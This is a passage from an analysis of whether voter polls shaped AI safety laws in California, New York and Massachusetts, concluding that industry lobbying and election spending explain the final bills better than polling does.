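The last two rows match the laws best, but the Massachusetts poll came after both states had acted. Its designers probably took the deadline and the fine from existing legislation, so the match shows that voters approved what legislators had already written. In the first four rows, the poll came before the law, and the law is weaker than the policy respondents were asked about.

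### Influence or coincidence?

Campaigners hoped polls would influence officials. Both sides of the fight over SB 1047 promoted polls that supported their position, and Care2's petition to Hochul cited the 84% figure from Beacon's poll.

Officials who cite polling as a reason for a decision are much harder to find. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the sponsors' announcement, published by the New York State Senate, cited warnings from experts and the "millions" that opponents had spent on lobbying, but did not mention a poll. Politicians seldom admit to following polls, so the omission is weak evidence that polls had no influence.

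The timing is mixed evidence that the poll influenced the RAISE Act. Shelter published Beacon's results on 9 June 2025, and the State Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1 that same month. The poll might have reassured a few senators, but with a 57-vote margin, the bill did not need it to pass. Six months later the poll was still in circulation, but Hochul tried to replace the bill. If the poll influenced the June vote, it is hard to explain why it had so little effect in December.

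Lobbying fits the details better. In both states, the main changes moved in the direction companies had requested, and where pollsters had asked about a provision, the changes usually went against the majority view. So few voters were following the legislation that a legislator who agreed to a smaller fine ran almost no risk of losing votes over it, while the affected companies were sure to notice.

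Election spending may strengthen this effect even if it doesn't change voters' minds. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians" about what will happen to those who take a side. Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores probably did not influence Hochul's draft, although she returned it the same week they began. Companies had already been lobbying for California's wording, and she had to deal with the bill before the 2026 session began.

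Public support may have had more influence on whether these states legislated at all. After his veto, Newsom could have dropped the subject, but he signed a milder bill, SB 53. Knowing that voters in both parties liked the idea of AI safety rules would have made signing it easier. So would his working group's report, Anthropic's endorsement and the weaker opposition to the bill, and nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

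Massachusetts offers little evidence that a favourable poll alone can get a bill passed. Five months after MassINC's poll, the House and Senate were still negotiating over the Senate's requirement for independent testing.
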